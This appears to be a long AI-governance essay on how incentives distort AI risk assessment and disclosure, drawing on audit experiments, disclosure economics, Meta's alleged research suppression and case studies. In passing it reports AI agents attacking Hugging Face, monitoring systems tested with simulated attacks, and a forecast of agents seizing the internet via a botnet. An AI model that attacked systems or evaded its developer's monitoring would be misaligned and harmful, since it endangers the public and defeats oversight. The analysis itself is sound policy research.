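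Koivula and Tlaie's plan comes closest to Gujarat's new system. AI companies would pay into a common fund run by an independent nonprofit. The fund would select and pay the assessors, and move them to a different company after a set period. A company that contributed 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million, which Koivula and Tlaie compare to the audit fees of large American companies. Assessors would also have a protected channel for reporting interference.

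### Which parts would work for AI

Central payment is the easiest part of the experiment to copy, and METR shows that an evaluator can manage without fees from AI companies. But METR still depends on the companies for access, and one that received a harsh review could refuse to let it evaluate the next model. Gujarat's plants could not legally refuse an audit, although about three in ten submitted none in a typical year. Centrally paid AI evaluators would therefore need a legal right of access. An industry fund would also differ from Gujarat's, because the researchers raised that money themselves. The experiment did not test whether a fund stays independent when the companies under audit can threaten to stop contributing.

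Random assignment is harder, since it works best when many auditors can do the same job. Latham & Watkins expect a shortage of qualified people in Illinois, because financial auditors may know little about AI safety and AI safety researchers may never have conducted a formal audit. Beth Barnes of METR writes that METR has to compete directly with frontier developers for staff. Choosing at random among two or three evaluators would add little, but taking the choice away from the company would still prevent it from replacing a strict evaluator with a lenient one. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as anyone evaluating a frontier developer would.

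Companies could reasonably object to being assigned an evaluator that can't protect their secrets. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for models that were already public, and had later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. A regulator could answer the objection by requiring every evaluator on its list to meet a security standard.

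The rechecks are the hardest part to apply to AI. An engineer can measure a chimney's emissions again the following week and compare them with a fixed legal limit. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* explains that AI models can give different answers to the same question. A developer may also have updated the model since the first test. Even if the model stayed the same, two honest evaluators could disagree. Suppose it does something dangerous in one of every 1,000 runs, and each evaluator tries 1,000 runs. Each has a 63% chance of seeing the behavior, so there is a 47% chance that only one of them sees it. A recheck that contradicted the first test would therefore be poor evidence of cheating.

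Many AI risks also have no agreed limit to test against. In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the evaluators could grade the rigor of Anthropic's arguments as sufficient, or as having significant or critical issues, and they never used the worst grade. These grades are expert judgments, and a second team could reasonably reach different ones. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, made up of government evaluators from nine countries and the European Union, wrote in its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (July 2026) that "we need shared ways to understand these systems". Guidance on the website of Britain's AI Security Institute acknowledges that government evaluators also lack enough time, computing power, access and expertise for repeated tests.

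A second team could still recheck some results by testing an archived copy of the same model, with enough runs to make chance disagreements rare. It could also plant the same simulated attacks in a company's monitoring system and count how many the system catches. The US standards agency NIST, which houses CAISI, has started a program that grades models on secret data, according to Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. Secret test data resembles an unannounced visit, because a developer can't prepare its model for questions it has never seen. It works better for measuring narrow skills with right and wrong answers than for estimating the chance that a model will evade its developer's control.

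Paying evaluators for accuracy depends on having a good way to recheck their findings. If a second team can offer only its own opinion, a bonus for agreement would teach evaluators to guess what that team will write. A regulator could instead pay a bonus for each weakness that someone else reproduces, but that would give evaluators no reason to be accurate when they conclude that a model is safe.

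Gujarat's plants also had a reason to act on accurate reports, since the regulator could shut down the worst polluters. Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but its audits have the same gap as the accord's, because a company could pass an honest audit by following a weak safety framework.

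## When a duty to disclose discourages testing

The auditors that Illinois will require can check the tests a developer has run, but they can't report results from tests nobody ran. A duty to disclose bad results may give a company a reason to avoid testing, since it can't be made to report what it doesn't know. Economists have studied this strategic ignorance for decades, and lawsuits against Meta have produced some evidence of it.

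### Why silence does not give a firm away

In theory, buyers could force firms to be candid without any law. Suppose every firm knows how dangerous its product is and some firms say nothing. Buyers will assume that a silent firm's product is about as dangerous as the average for the silent group, so the safest firm in that group gains by publishing its result. The average for the remaining silent firms is then worse, which gives the next safest firm a reason to publish, and so on until only the maker of the most dangerous product is silent. The economist Sanford Grossman made a version of this "unraveling" argument in 1981.

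The argument fails if some firms have never tested their products. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) point out in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* that buyers then can't tell whether a silent firm is hiding a bad result or has none. Buyers will trust every silent firm a little less but won't assume the worst, so a firm with a bad result can hide among the firms that never tested. Some buyers won't react to silence at all. Li, Peitz and Zhao model consumers who don't know that a possibly harmful ingredient exists and so can't wonder why nobody mentions it.

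Outsiders have the same difficulty with AI developers. When the Midas Project complained that OpenAI had not published the risk assessments it had promised for its latest models, outsiders could not tell from the lack of publication alone whether OpenAI had skipped the assessments or had done them and kept the results private.

### What a test is worth to the firm

Polinsky and Shavell's model shows how a duty to disclose affects the decision to test. Each firm sells a different product and doesn't know that product's expected harm, *h*, the average loss it will cause a buyer. The firm can pay for a test that reveals *h*. Its profit, π(*h*), falls as *h* rises, because people pay less for a product they believe is dangerous. E means the average over possible values of *h*. The starting assumption is that the firm doesn't have to compensate anyone for harm.

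Under mandatory disclosure, a firm earns E[π(*h*)] on average if it tests and π(E[*h*]) if it doesn't, because buyers assume an untested product is as dangerous as the average product. The test is therefore worth E[π(*h*)] − π(E[*h*]) to the firm.

Suppose buyers' values for a product are spread evenly from 0 to 10, each unit costs 2 to make, and the harm is either 0 or 4 with equal chance. At a price *p*, everyone who values the product at more than *p* + *h* buys it, where *h* is the harm buyers expect. The most profitable price is 6 − *h*/2, and the profit per potential buyer is then (8 − *h*)²/40. This is 1.6 if buyers know the product is harmless, 0.4 if they know it is harmful, and 0.9 if nobody knows and they assume a harm of 2. A firm that tests earns an average of 1.0, so the test is worth 0.10, because the firm can set the right price for each result.

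Under voluntary disclosure, the firm can hide a bad result. Suppose half of all firms test. Out of every four firms, one publishes a good result, one hides a bad result and two have no result. The average harm among the three silent firms is (4 + 2 + 2)/3, or about 2.67, and each of them earns about 0.71.

| | Mandatory disclosure | Voluntary disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Profit after a good result | 1.6 | 1.6 |
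| Profit after a bad result | 0.4 | 0.71 |
| Profit without testing | 0.9 | 0.71 |
| Value of the test to the firm | 0.10 | 0.44 |

A firm whose test costs 0.3 will therefore run it only if the law lets the firm withhold the result. The right to withhold makes testing more attractive because it softens the effect of a bad result and makes buyers suspicious of firms that disclose no result.

More testing isn't always better, however. Polinsky and Shavell prove that with demand like this, a test is worth twice as much to society as to a firm under mandatory disclosure. Here it is worth 0.20 to society and 0.10 to the firm. Society loses nothing if a disclosure duty prevents a test that costs 0.3, but the duty would also prevent a worthwhile test that costs 0.12.

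Either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can therefore be better overall. In one of Polinsky and Shavell's examples, social welfare averages 0.79 per firm under mandatory disclosure and 0.70 under voluntary disclosure. When they raise the chance that a product is of the more harmful kind from 20% to 75%, mandatory disclosure stops all testing, and welfare is slightly higher under voluntary disclosure, at 0.163 compared with 0.150. A weakly enforced duty to disclose falls between the two rules. Dahm, González and Porteiro (2018), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, find that stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting but also discourages firms from looking for information.

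A firm in Polinsky and Shavell's model would never refuse a free test, because knowing *h* always helps it set its price. It would refuse only if knowing *h* also harmed it in some other way. Suppose a bad result also led to a lawsuit costing the firm 0.5, which it could avoid by never testing. Under mandatory disclosure, the test would then be worth 0.10 − 0.25 = −0.15, and the firm would refuse it even if it were free. Former researchers at Meta have described something like this.

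### Meta's research after the 2021 leak

In 2021 the whistleblower Frances Haugen released many internal Facebook documents, including research on how the company's products affected teenagers. Two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified at the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Hidden Harms* hearing in September 2025. According to AFP's *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025), six current and former employees alleged that after Congress began scrutinizing Meta in 2021, its lawyers screened, edited and sometimes vetoed sensitive safety research.

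According to TechYes, Sattizahn and Savage also said that lawyers had discouraged, and even threatened, researchers who wanted to collect data that would confirm a problem. The lawyers allegedly feared that a written record would make Meta liable unless it removed a large group of active users. Meta replied that the examples were cherry-picked and that it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues related to its virtual reality division. That number is hard to interpret without a comparable figure from before the leak and a list of the studies Meta turned down.

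In an email disclosed through a lawsuit by New Mexico, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that Apple "doesn't seem to study any of this stuff", according to AppleInsider's *Mark Zuckerberg continues to blame Apple for Meta's problems*. He apparently thought that doing research had hurt Meta and that Apple had avoided the same harm by not doing it. But the email doesn't show that Meta stopped its research. According to a summary by Particle.news, staff discussed handling sensitive studies by centralizing access to them, outsourcing them or disbanding some teams. Staff favored centralizing access, which would make leaks less likely without necessarily reducing research.

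Other documents suggest that Meta did abandon or refuse some studies. In 2020 its scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen on Project Mercury, and found that people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The American Bazaar reports that US school districts suing Meta say in court filings that the company then shut the research down. Meta may instead have ended the project because its methods were poor. The project also began before the leak, so if Meta did stop it for fear of the findings, that fear did not depend on Haugen. Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* reports that documents unredacted in October 2026 show that Meta rebuffed internal efforts to study social media's effects on teenagers' health.

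Some of the evidence suggests only that companies keep research secret, not that they avoid doing it. In August 2026 a senior data analyst at Meta defended keeping the company's user research private, telling a Tennessee jury that the leak had shown people could misinterpret it (Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*). But internal research can harm a company even when it isn't published. AP reported that jurors in New Mexico watched a deposition in which Zuckerberg faced questions about what Meta had learned from its own studies.

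The testimony and documents make it likely that Meta discouraged some research for legal reasons, but nobody has measured the total effect. A study of medical devices comes closer, although it measured innovation rather than testing. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration ended a reporting exemption and released 6 million adverse event reports that the public had not seen. Kao and Cunningham (2026), in *Negative Product Disclosure and Innovation*, found that innovation in the affected markets fell by 17%. Firms reacted mainly to news about competitors' products and much less to losing the ability to withhold bad news about their own. This is some reason to doubt that fear of exposure always dominates a company's decisions.

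### Required testing, strict liability and safe harbors

The most direct remedy is to require the test as well as the disclosure. Polinsky and Shavell agree that if regulators could control testing perfectly, mandatory disclosure would be the right rule. But a regulator can require only the tests it has thought of. US bicycle manufacturers must test their brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one, and don't have to test how long the brake cables last. Mattress manufacturers must test how well a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether its smoke is toxic.

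Writing such rules for AI is even harder. Jackson, Raman and colleagues note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) that the EU's code of practice asks developers to use "state of the art" methods of risk assessment without defining them, and that experts don't agree on which methods qualify. A developer could comply by choosing a test that is unlikely to find anything. The model also assumes that a test reveals the true danger, but an AI system may behave well in a thousand trial runs and badly in the next.

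Strict liability makes a firm pay for the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Buyers no longer need to worry about *h*, because the firm will compensate them. The firm gains nothing by hiding a bad result, so mandatory and voluntary disclosure have the same effect. But in the example the test is again worth only 0.10, now because the firm learns from it what its compensation costs will be, so the firm still won't pay 0.3 for it. Under a negligence rule, which makes firms pay only if they were careless, the model's firms take just enough care to avoid liability, and the choice between disclosure rules matters as before.

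These results leave out an important reason to test, which is to fix what the test finds. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, firms choose their precautions before they learn *h*. Suppose instead that a firm that discovered the harm could remove it for an extra 2 per unit. After a bad result it would earn 0.9 instead of 0.4, and the test would be worth 0.35, enough to justify spending 0.3 on it. This holds under strict liability, and under mandatory disclosure if buyers believe the repair works. AI developers can often retrain a system or restrict what it does, so the basic model probably overstates how much a duty to disclose would discourage them from testing.

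The argument for letting firms stay silent also assumes that the victims are the customers. If an AI agent attacks a power grid, most of the people who lose electricity will never have bought anything from its developer. Demand for the model may then depend very little on the danger, and without liability the developer has little commercial reason to look for it under either disclosure rule. The argument is therefore much weaker for AI risks to the public than for the risks of an ordinary consumer product.

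Liability could give a developer the missing reason to test, but only up to the amount it can pay, and a catastrophe could cost far more. In *Uncertain product risk, information acquisition, and product liability*, Friehe and Schulte find that a firm may investigate too little when it isn't liable for all the harm. They also find that firms can investigate too much, even with full liability. *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure* concludes that the choice between mandatory disclosure and liability depends partly on whether the firm faces substantial liability.

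A safe harbor protects a company from some penalties if it looks for a problem and reports it promptly. In the lawsuit example, waiving the 0.5 would raise the value of the test from −0.15 back to 0.10. Waiving compensation as well as fines, however, would encourage disclosure at the victims' expense. A company might also run a cursory test to qualify, so the protection should depend on how thorough the test was, which again requires defining a good test.

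### Warnings that help rivals

An AI developer may have another reason to stay silent. A warning that its model is dangerous also suggests that the developer is ahead of its competitors, so the warning can look like marketing. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and began helping defenders repair their systems. OpenAI's Sam Altman called the presentation "fear-based marketing".

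Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a developer that has found verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. The developer may be "advanced", meaning that it has reached a milestone that its rival hasn't reached but still could. The rival can't see whether the developer is advanced. A public warning lets others protect themselves, for example by patching software, but may also lead the rival to speed up its research.

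| Symbol | Meaning | Value in this example |
|---|---|---|
| q | Chance that a developer with a dangerous finding is advanced | 0.6 |
| u | Chance of facing an advanced developer above which the rival gains by speeding up | 0.4 |
| K_H | Loss to an advanced developer if the rival speeds up | 3 |
| K_L | Loss to a less advanced developer if the rival speeds up | 1 |
| b | Developer's benefit from warning, including any reward | 2.3 |
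| k | Developer's cost of preparing the warning | Anywhere from 0 to C, with equal likelihood |
| C | Highest possible cost of preparing the warning | 6 |
| x | Chance that the rival speeds up after a warning | 0.5 (calculated) |

A developer issues a warning if the warning's benefit, b, exceeds its cost, k, plus the expected loss to the rival. An advanced developer therefore warns if k is below b − K_H·x, and a less advanced one warns if k is below b − K_L·x.

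The rival can't settle on always speeding up. If it did, advanced developers would expect to lose 3 from a warning worth 2.3 and would stay silent. All warnings would then come from less advanced developers, and speeding up wouldn't pay. Nor can the rival settle on never speeding up, because both kinds of developer would then warn equally often, 60% of warnings would come from advanced developers, and the rival would be missing a profitable chance. Ding's solution, when q is greater than u and the result is below 1, is

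x = b / [K_H + (1 − q)·u·(K_H − K_L)/(q − u)] = 2.3/4.6 = 0.5.

The rival speeds up after half of the warnings. Advanced developers, who have the most valuable lead, report a finding if preparing the warning costs less than 0.8, which happens about 13% of the time. Less advanced developers report if it costs less than 1.8, which happens 30% of the time. Out of 100 dangerous findings, advanced developers report 8 of their 60 and the others report 12 of their 40. Exactly 40% of warnings come from advanced developers, which leaves the rival indifferent between speeding up and keeping to its schedule.

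If a law made developers publish every dangerous finding, 60% of the findings would come from advanced developers, so the rival would speed up after each one. An advanced developer would lose 3 with each finding it published, which gives it a further reason not to run the test.

Rewards for warning have a similar side effect. Raising b from 2.3 to 2.76 increases warnings from 20 to 24 per 100 findings, but the rival now speeds up after 60% of them, so accelerations rise from 10 to about 14. The share of warnings that come from advanced developers stays at 40%, so a regulator who studied only the published warnings would see no sign that the race had intensified.

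Ding shows that warnings reduce the risk of an accident if developers get no outside reward and gain only by preventing an accident that would hurt them too, because they wouldn't otherwise accept the burden of giving them. A reward, which for Ding includes a safe harbor, can lead developers to give warnings that don't reduce the risk. In Ding's numerical example, unrewarded warnings lower the chance of an accident by 0.020 percentage points. A reward of 1.725 nearly doubles the reduction to 0.039 points, but a reward of 6.25 makes warnings raise the risk by 0.077 points.

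A confidential channel that lets a developer warn defenders without the rival's knowledge does better. If a confidential warning is worth 2.0 to the developer, instead of 2.3 for a public one, because it reaches fewer people, an advanced developer will warn publicly only if its expected loss to the rival is at most the difference of 0.3. The rival's chance of speeding up after a public warning therefore falls from 50% to 10%. Advanced developers now report 33% of their findings through one of the two channels, and less advanced developers report 37%.

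Some of Ding's assumptions fit frontier AI well. Developers watch one another closely. OpenAI, for example, says it began work on the Navier–Stokes problem, an open problem in mathematics, within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere, though it was reacting to news of progress rather than a safety warning. OpenAI also expanded its program of cybersecurity access for trusted users shortly after Anthropic's April announcement, but the program had existed since February, and Ding acknowledges that public records can't show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's plans.

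The model's assumption that rivals learn about progress only from the warning fits less well. Anthropic published benchmark results with its announcement, and developers routinely advertise what their models can do. So the problem is probably most serious for internal models that outsiders haven't heard of. Ding also assumes that the rival still has a chance to catch up, since news of an unbeatable lead would discourage it. In Kao and Cunningham's study, bad news about competitors' medical devices was associated with less innovation, perhaps because companies don't want to copy a device that injures patients. AI developers may be eager to copy a model that can break into computers.

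Reports made through a confidential channel also have to stay secret. California already exempts incident reports under SB 53 from its public records law, and a similar rule could cover dangerous test results. But the people who receive a warning have to act on it, and if hundreds of software companies suddenly began patching the same kind of flaw, a rival could guess why.

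## What the cases share, and the argument that AI governance must respond

In each of the six cases of failure or disputed disclosure, people close to a system had information that others needed.

| Case | Who had the information | Who lacked it | Main pressure | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space shuttle Challenger | Thiokol's engineers and some Marshall managers | Officials who approved the launch | Launch schedule and an important customer | The accident and a presidential commission |
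| Boeing 737 MAX | Boeing's engineers and test pilots | The FAA, airlines and pilots | Rivalry with Airbus and the cost of pilot training | Two crashes and Boeing's internal records |
| Fukushima Daiichi | TEPCO's tsunami specialists and their managers | The public, and the regulator until four days before | Fear of shutdowns and lawsuits | The disaster and a criminal trial |
| Cruise | Cruise's engineers, executives and lawyers | Three regulators | Bad publicity and the risk to its permits | Cruise's full video and word from another agency |
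| Epic's sepsis model | Epic, which knew how it had defined sepsis | Hospitals | Unclear; possibly sales | An outside test at the University of Michigan |
| OpenAI's agents | Staff who handled the alarms | Some of OpenAI's leaders, the organizations affected and the public | Haste to test, and possibly embarrassment | Hugging Face, outside researchers, insiders and the Australian government |

At NASA, Boeing and OpenAI, important information did not reach senior people who could have acted on it. At TEPCO and Cruise, senior managers had the information but regulators did not. A duty to inform the regulator would help with a company like Cruise. It would help less when the person who signs the report does not know about the problem, so it should come with a duty to ask the staff who would know.

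Timing explains more of the cases than profit or regulatory capture does. At NASA, Boeing and TEPCO, taking a warning seriously would have caused immediate problems, while the accident might never happen. The same may be true of OpenAI's decision to let a test continue after an alarm. Profit can't explain every case, because NASA had no shareholders, and regulatory capture can't either, because NHTSA penalized Cruise for leaving the dragging out of its report.

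Cruise differs from the other cases because the harm had already happened and only the account of it was in question. Nobody has shown that sales influenced Epic's accuracy figures, and honest error would explain them equally well.

### Why failures can't show how often this happens

Investigators studied most of these organizations because something had gone wrong, which makes them a poor sample for estimating how often incentives distort risk assessments. Suppose that 2,000 of 10,000 hazardous projects have a distorted risk assessment, and that 1% of those end in disaster, compared with 0.1% of the other 8,000. There will be 28 disasters, and investigators will find a distorted assessment behind 20 of them. Someone who read only the accident reports would think that 71% of projects had distorted assessments, when only 20% did.

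Selection also hides the 1,980 distorted assessments in the example that never lead to a disaster, because nobody looks into them. Accident reports can therefore make distorted assessments seem more common than they are while revealing only a small fraction of the cases.

Hindsight adds a further bias. After a disaster, investigators search the files for a warning, and in a large organization they will probably find one. They rarely count the equally urgent warnings about disasters that never happened, so it is hard to know how often managers were right to overrule an engineer.

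A list of scandals also cannot show that prompt disclosure is rare, because companies that report a danger promptly seldom end up on the list. Even OpenAI's record is mixed. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the company told both the public and the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face attack.

Checking organizations that were not chosen for their failures gives better estimates of how often assessments are distorted. Duflo and colleagues did this with ordinary factories in Gujarat. Nobody has published a comparable check of frontier developers, so the rate among them is unknown. A regulator could estimate it by repeating a random sample of the developers' published tests, including tests from companies that have had no incident.

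Individual cases are still good evidence of how a safeguard can fail. Boeing's engineers asked about the weaknesses of MCAS, but their concerns did not reach the FAA. One such case is enough to show that knowledge inside a company does not always reach the regulator by itself.

### The argument in premises

The argument for acting on these incentives in AI has five premises:

1. AI developers, and the operators that use their systems, have most of the information about the risks.
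2. They often gain by not looking for a risk, understating it or reporting it late.
3. Checks that depend on their goodwill tend to have the same bias.
4. Errors about AI in critical infrastructure could do grave harm.
5. Governance can change the incentives at an acceptable cost.

If all of these are true, setting safety standards is not enough, because someone has to find out whether a system meets them. Suppose a law bans the release of any model that its developer's own risk assessment finds dangerous. Ten of 100 models are dangerous, but five of the ten belong to developers who will report that their models are safe whatever they find. The law stops only the other five. A stricter definition of "dangerous" would not change this, because those developers would still report that their models are safe.

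The argument holds even if most developers are honest. A regulator who can't tell honest reports from dishonest ones has to discount them all, which is unfair to careful companies and gives them less reason to be careful.

### Whether anyone knows the risk

Developers have more information than outsiders but may still not know how dangerous their models are. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported doubts about both the science of evaluation and the evaluators' independence. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues for licensing private verifiers, instead of just paying the government's center to run the tests, on the ground that "the tests don't exist yet". If nobody can measure the risk, it may be unclear what an honest estimate would look like.

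An honest estimate follows the evidence regardless of who gains, though it can still be wrong. Outsiders can partly check for this honesty without knowing the true risk, by asking whether the developer chose its tests before seeing any results, whether it reported all the results, and how it dealt with uncertainty. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that a search for evidence of danger must be honest enough that it "could also turn up evidence of a lack of danger" (quoted by Lawfare). Likewise, a search for reassurance should be honest enough that it could turn up evidence of danger.

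Developers also make smaller predictions that someone can check against results. Suppose a developer says its monitoring catches 95% of simulated attacks, and an outside team finds that it misses 20 out of 100. If the developer were right, the chance of a result that bad would be less than one in a million. Outsiders could not infer a motive from one such error. But if a developer's predictions kept erring on the reassuring side, they would have reason to suspect bias, even if the science were immature.

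Weak science also leaves more room for wishful thinking. TEPCO's managers found it easier to set aside the 15.7-meter estimate because experts disagreed about the forecast behind it. Immature science does justify leniency toward estimates that turn out wrong. Penalties are better suited to conduct a developer can control, such as leaving out a test result. Some omissions involve no difficult science, as when Cruise did not write that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

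The premise that one organization has most of the information needs adjusting for operators. A hospital using an AI model may know very little about how the supplier tested it, and the supplier may never hear how it performs there.

### The case for reputation, insurance and liability

Companies may already have good reasons to be candid. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes a "Race to the Top" that works through reputation. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom joined because of a responsible practice. He asks these recruits to mention the practice to the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it once a few candidates have done so. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

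Courts may reward careful companies too. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that a developer can reduce both its risks and its legal costs by documenting its safety work. American courts judge negligence by how much care was reasonable, which can be more than an industry usually takes. In a 1932 case, a tugboat lacked a working radio receiver, as was common at the time. The court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost without one.

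By the same reasoning, a court could hold an AI developer to a voluntary standard. The US standards agency NIST suggests that developers plan how to halt work on a system that poses an unacceptable risk. Kierans and colleagues observe that many frontier developers appear to have no such plan, and think this may already breach the developers' duty of care. They also cite nuclear security research in which judges, attorneys and insurers confirmed that good records of how a company manages risk can reduce its liability and make it easier to insure.

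Insurers could be especially useful because they lose money when a client understates a risk, whereas an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. An insurer could require tests before covering a developer and charge careless developers more.

All these incentives are limited because they depend on information the company controls. A recruit can see that a company has published a safety framework but can't see that it dropped a worrying study. Amodei also has a stake in his account of the recruits, and he doesn't think reputation is enough. He calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" and wants Congress to legislate because that is "the only way to ensure universal compliance" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

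Liability can also discourage research and record-keeping, as it allegedly did at Meta. Good records hurt a company that found a danger and carried on, although they help one that dealt with it.

Victims also need information. Kierans and colleagues describe how patients may be unable to show whether a clinician or an AI system caused their injury. The European Union considered a directive that would have given claimants access to developers' records on high-risk systems, but abandoned it in 2025.

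Insurers, meanwhile, have been moving away from AI, and an insurer that won't pay for AI's mistakes has no financial reason to inspect the AI. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported in November that AI exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and that most policyholders had not checked whether they were still covered. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

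Insurers' retreat from AI might be temporary. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) proposes four policy interventions to develop an AI insurance market in the United States. But if the market needs government help to develop, it is hardly an alternative to governance.

Catastrophes would remain a problem even in a healthy insurance market. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Its insurance did not fully cover even its $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

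Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $500 billion in damage, and its developer could pay at most $50 billion. A precaution that halves the chance is worth $250 million a year to society but only $25 million to the developer. If the precaution costs $100 million, a developer that considers only its own liability will not pay for it.

The United States accepts a similar gap for nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps an operator's liability at the maximum insurance available to the industry. Kierans and colleagues note that the cap ensures quick compensation but does not limit the harm. They see it as a possible model for AI, with a federal body certifying good safety practices. AI developers would presumably have to submit to inspection in exchange for the cap, so the scheme would still rely on someone checking their claims.

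Reputation, insurance and liability therefore reward some candor, and would reward more if outsiders had better information. They are a good reason to keep new rules modest where the harm is small enough to insure and easy to trace. A large attack on a power grid would probably be too large to insure and hard to trace.

### When developers gain by exaggerating danger

Developers can also profit from making AI sound more dangerous than it is, because a frightening warning can advertise a product's power and attract investors. In April 2026, Sam Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" and compared its handling of Claude Mythos to telling people you are about to drop a bomb on them and then selling them a shelter for $100 million (Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026)).

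David Sacks thinks Anthropic warns about AI's dangers to win rules that keep out smaller competitors. In October 2025, as the White House's AI czar, he said the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups (Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

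Both men have interests of their own. Altman sells a competing product, and a customer who dismisses Anthropic's warning may also dismiss its model. Yet he has expressed similar fears. That same April, he wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified", according to Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*. He wrote this between a firebombing and a shooting near his property, though OpenAI said the shooting was unrelated. At the end of November, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Sacks belongs to an administration that prefers self-regulation and has an interest in discrediting people who ask for stricter rules.

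A developer may exaggerate one danger and understate another. Saying that AI in general could become uncontrollable makes a company look important and commits it to little, but admitting that its own agents broke into a website last month brings subpoenas and angry customers. We would therefore expect companies to be more forthcoming about future dangers across the industry than about their own recent failures. OpenAI's record in 2026 fits this pattern fairly well, though one company's record is little evidence.

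A company's warnings are more credible when it also delays its own work, because a company that was only pretending to worry would be less likely to accept the delay. According to VandeHei and Allen, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had recently delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, reported that OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. These delays are imperfect evidence, since outsiders can't know when the training would have started anyway.

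Outside experts can correct an exaggerated warning if they have enough detail to check it. On November 30, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind encryption standards meant to protect privacy in the coming decades. Cryptographers set up an emergency review group, and experts noted that the attack would need an impractical amount of computing power. The public got a more measured account than the first headlines might have given, because people with no stake in Anthropic's success could examine the result.

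The premise should change because developers sometimes gain by understating danger and sometimes by overstating it. The safest claim is that their incentives can bias an assessment in either direction. This makes independent checking more important, and the reward for accuracy should discourage both kinds of error. Gujarat's bonus did this, since a reading that was too high counted against an auditor as much as one that was too low.

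In *The AI warnings are coming from inside the lab*, Newton (2026) calls frontier developers "lousy messengers" on AI safety but thinks ignoring them would be foolish. That seems the right attitude to any warning from an interested party that knows more than its audience.

### Checks that a company can withdraw

Anthropic's embedded evaluators are the best current counterexample to the idea that voluntary checks share the company's bias. In October 2026, the company began giving a team from METR the kind of access its own employees have, and METR will publish the results. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out criteria for independence, including that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally.

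In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that this can last. Amodei defends the idea by pointing out that banks have supervisors working among their staff, but banks have them only because governments require it. Karpf expects evaluators who do similar work for a fifth of the pay to eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic, and he expects industry to capture any monitoring that no government enforces. He quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

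Anthropic concedes part of this. It pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, but has said that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Amodei has acknowledged that although Anthropic's risk reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball (2026), *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

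Karpf's prediction is too sweeping. METR has published weaknesses it found in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitoring, so a voluntary check can produce unwelcome results. Employee-like access may also let evaluators see more than many government inspectors can. But the arrangement with Anthropic is only about two months old, and nobody knows what the company would do if METR reported something that threatened a major release.

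Voluntary checks have another limitation, even when everyone acts in good faith. The developers most willing to let evaluators in are probably those with the least to hide. If a careless developer refuses, the public learns mostly about the careful ones, even though the careless one matters most. The premise therefore holds in a weaker form. A voluntary check can be honest, but the public can't rely on it to reach every developer or to continue when the findings become damaging to the developer.

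### How grave the harm could be

The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody and did little economic damage, as Amodei acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Because Amodei leads a company that can gain from such warnings, his forecast deserves as much scrutiny as a reassuring one.

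The argument doesn't depend on it. Blackouts and contaminated water can kill people whatever causes them. Outsiders don't know how much power and water equipment AI already controls, since no US agency publishes a register.

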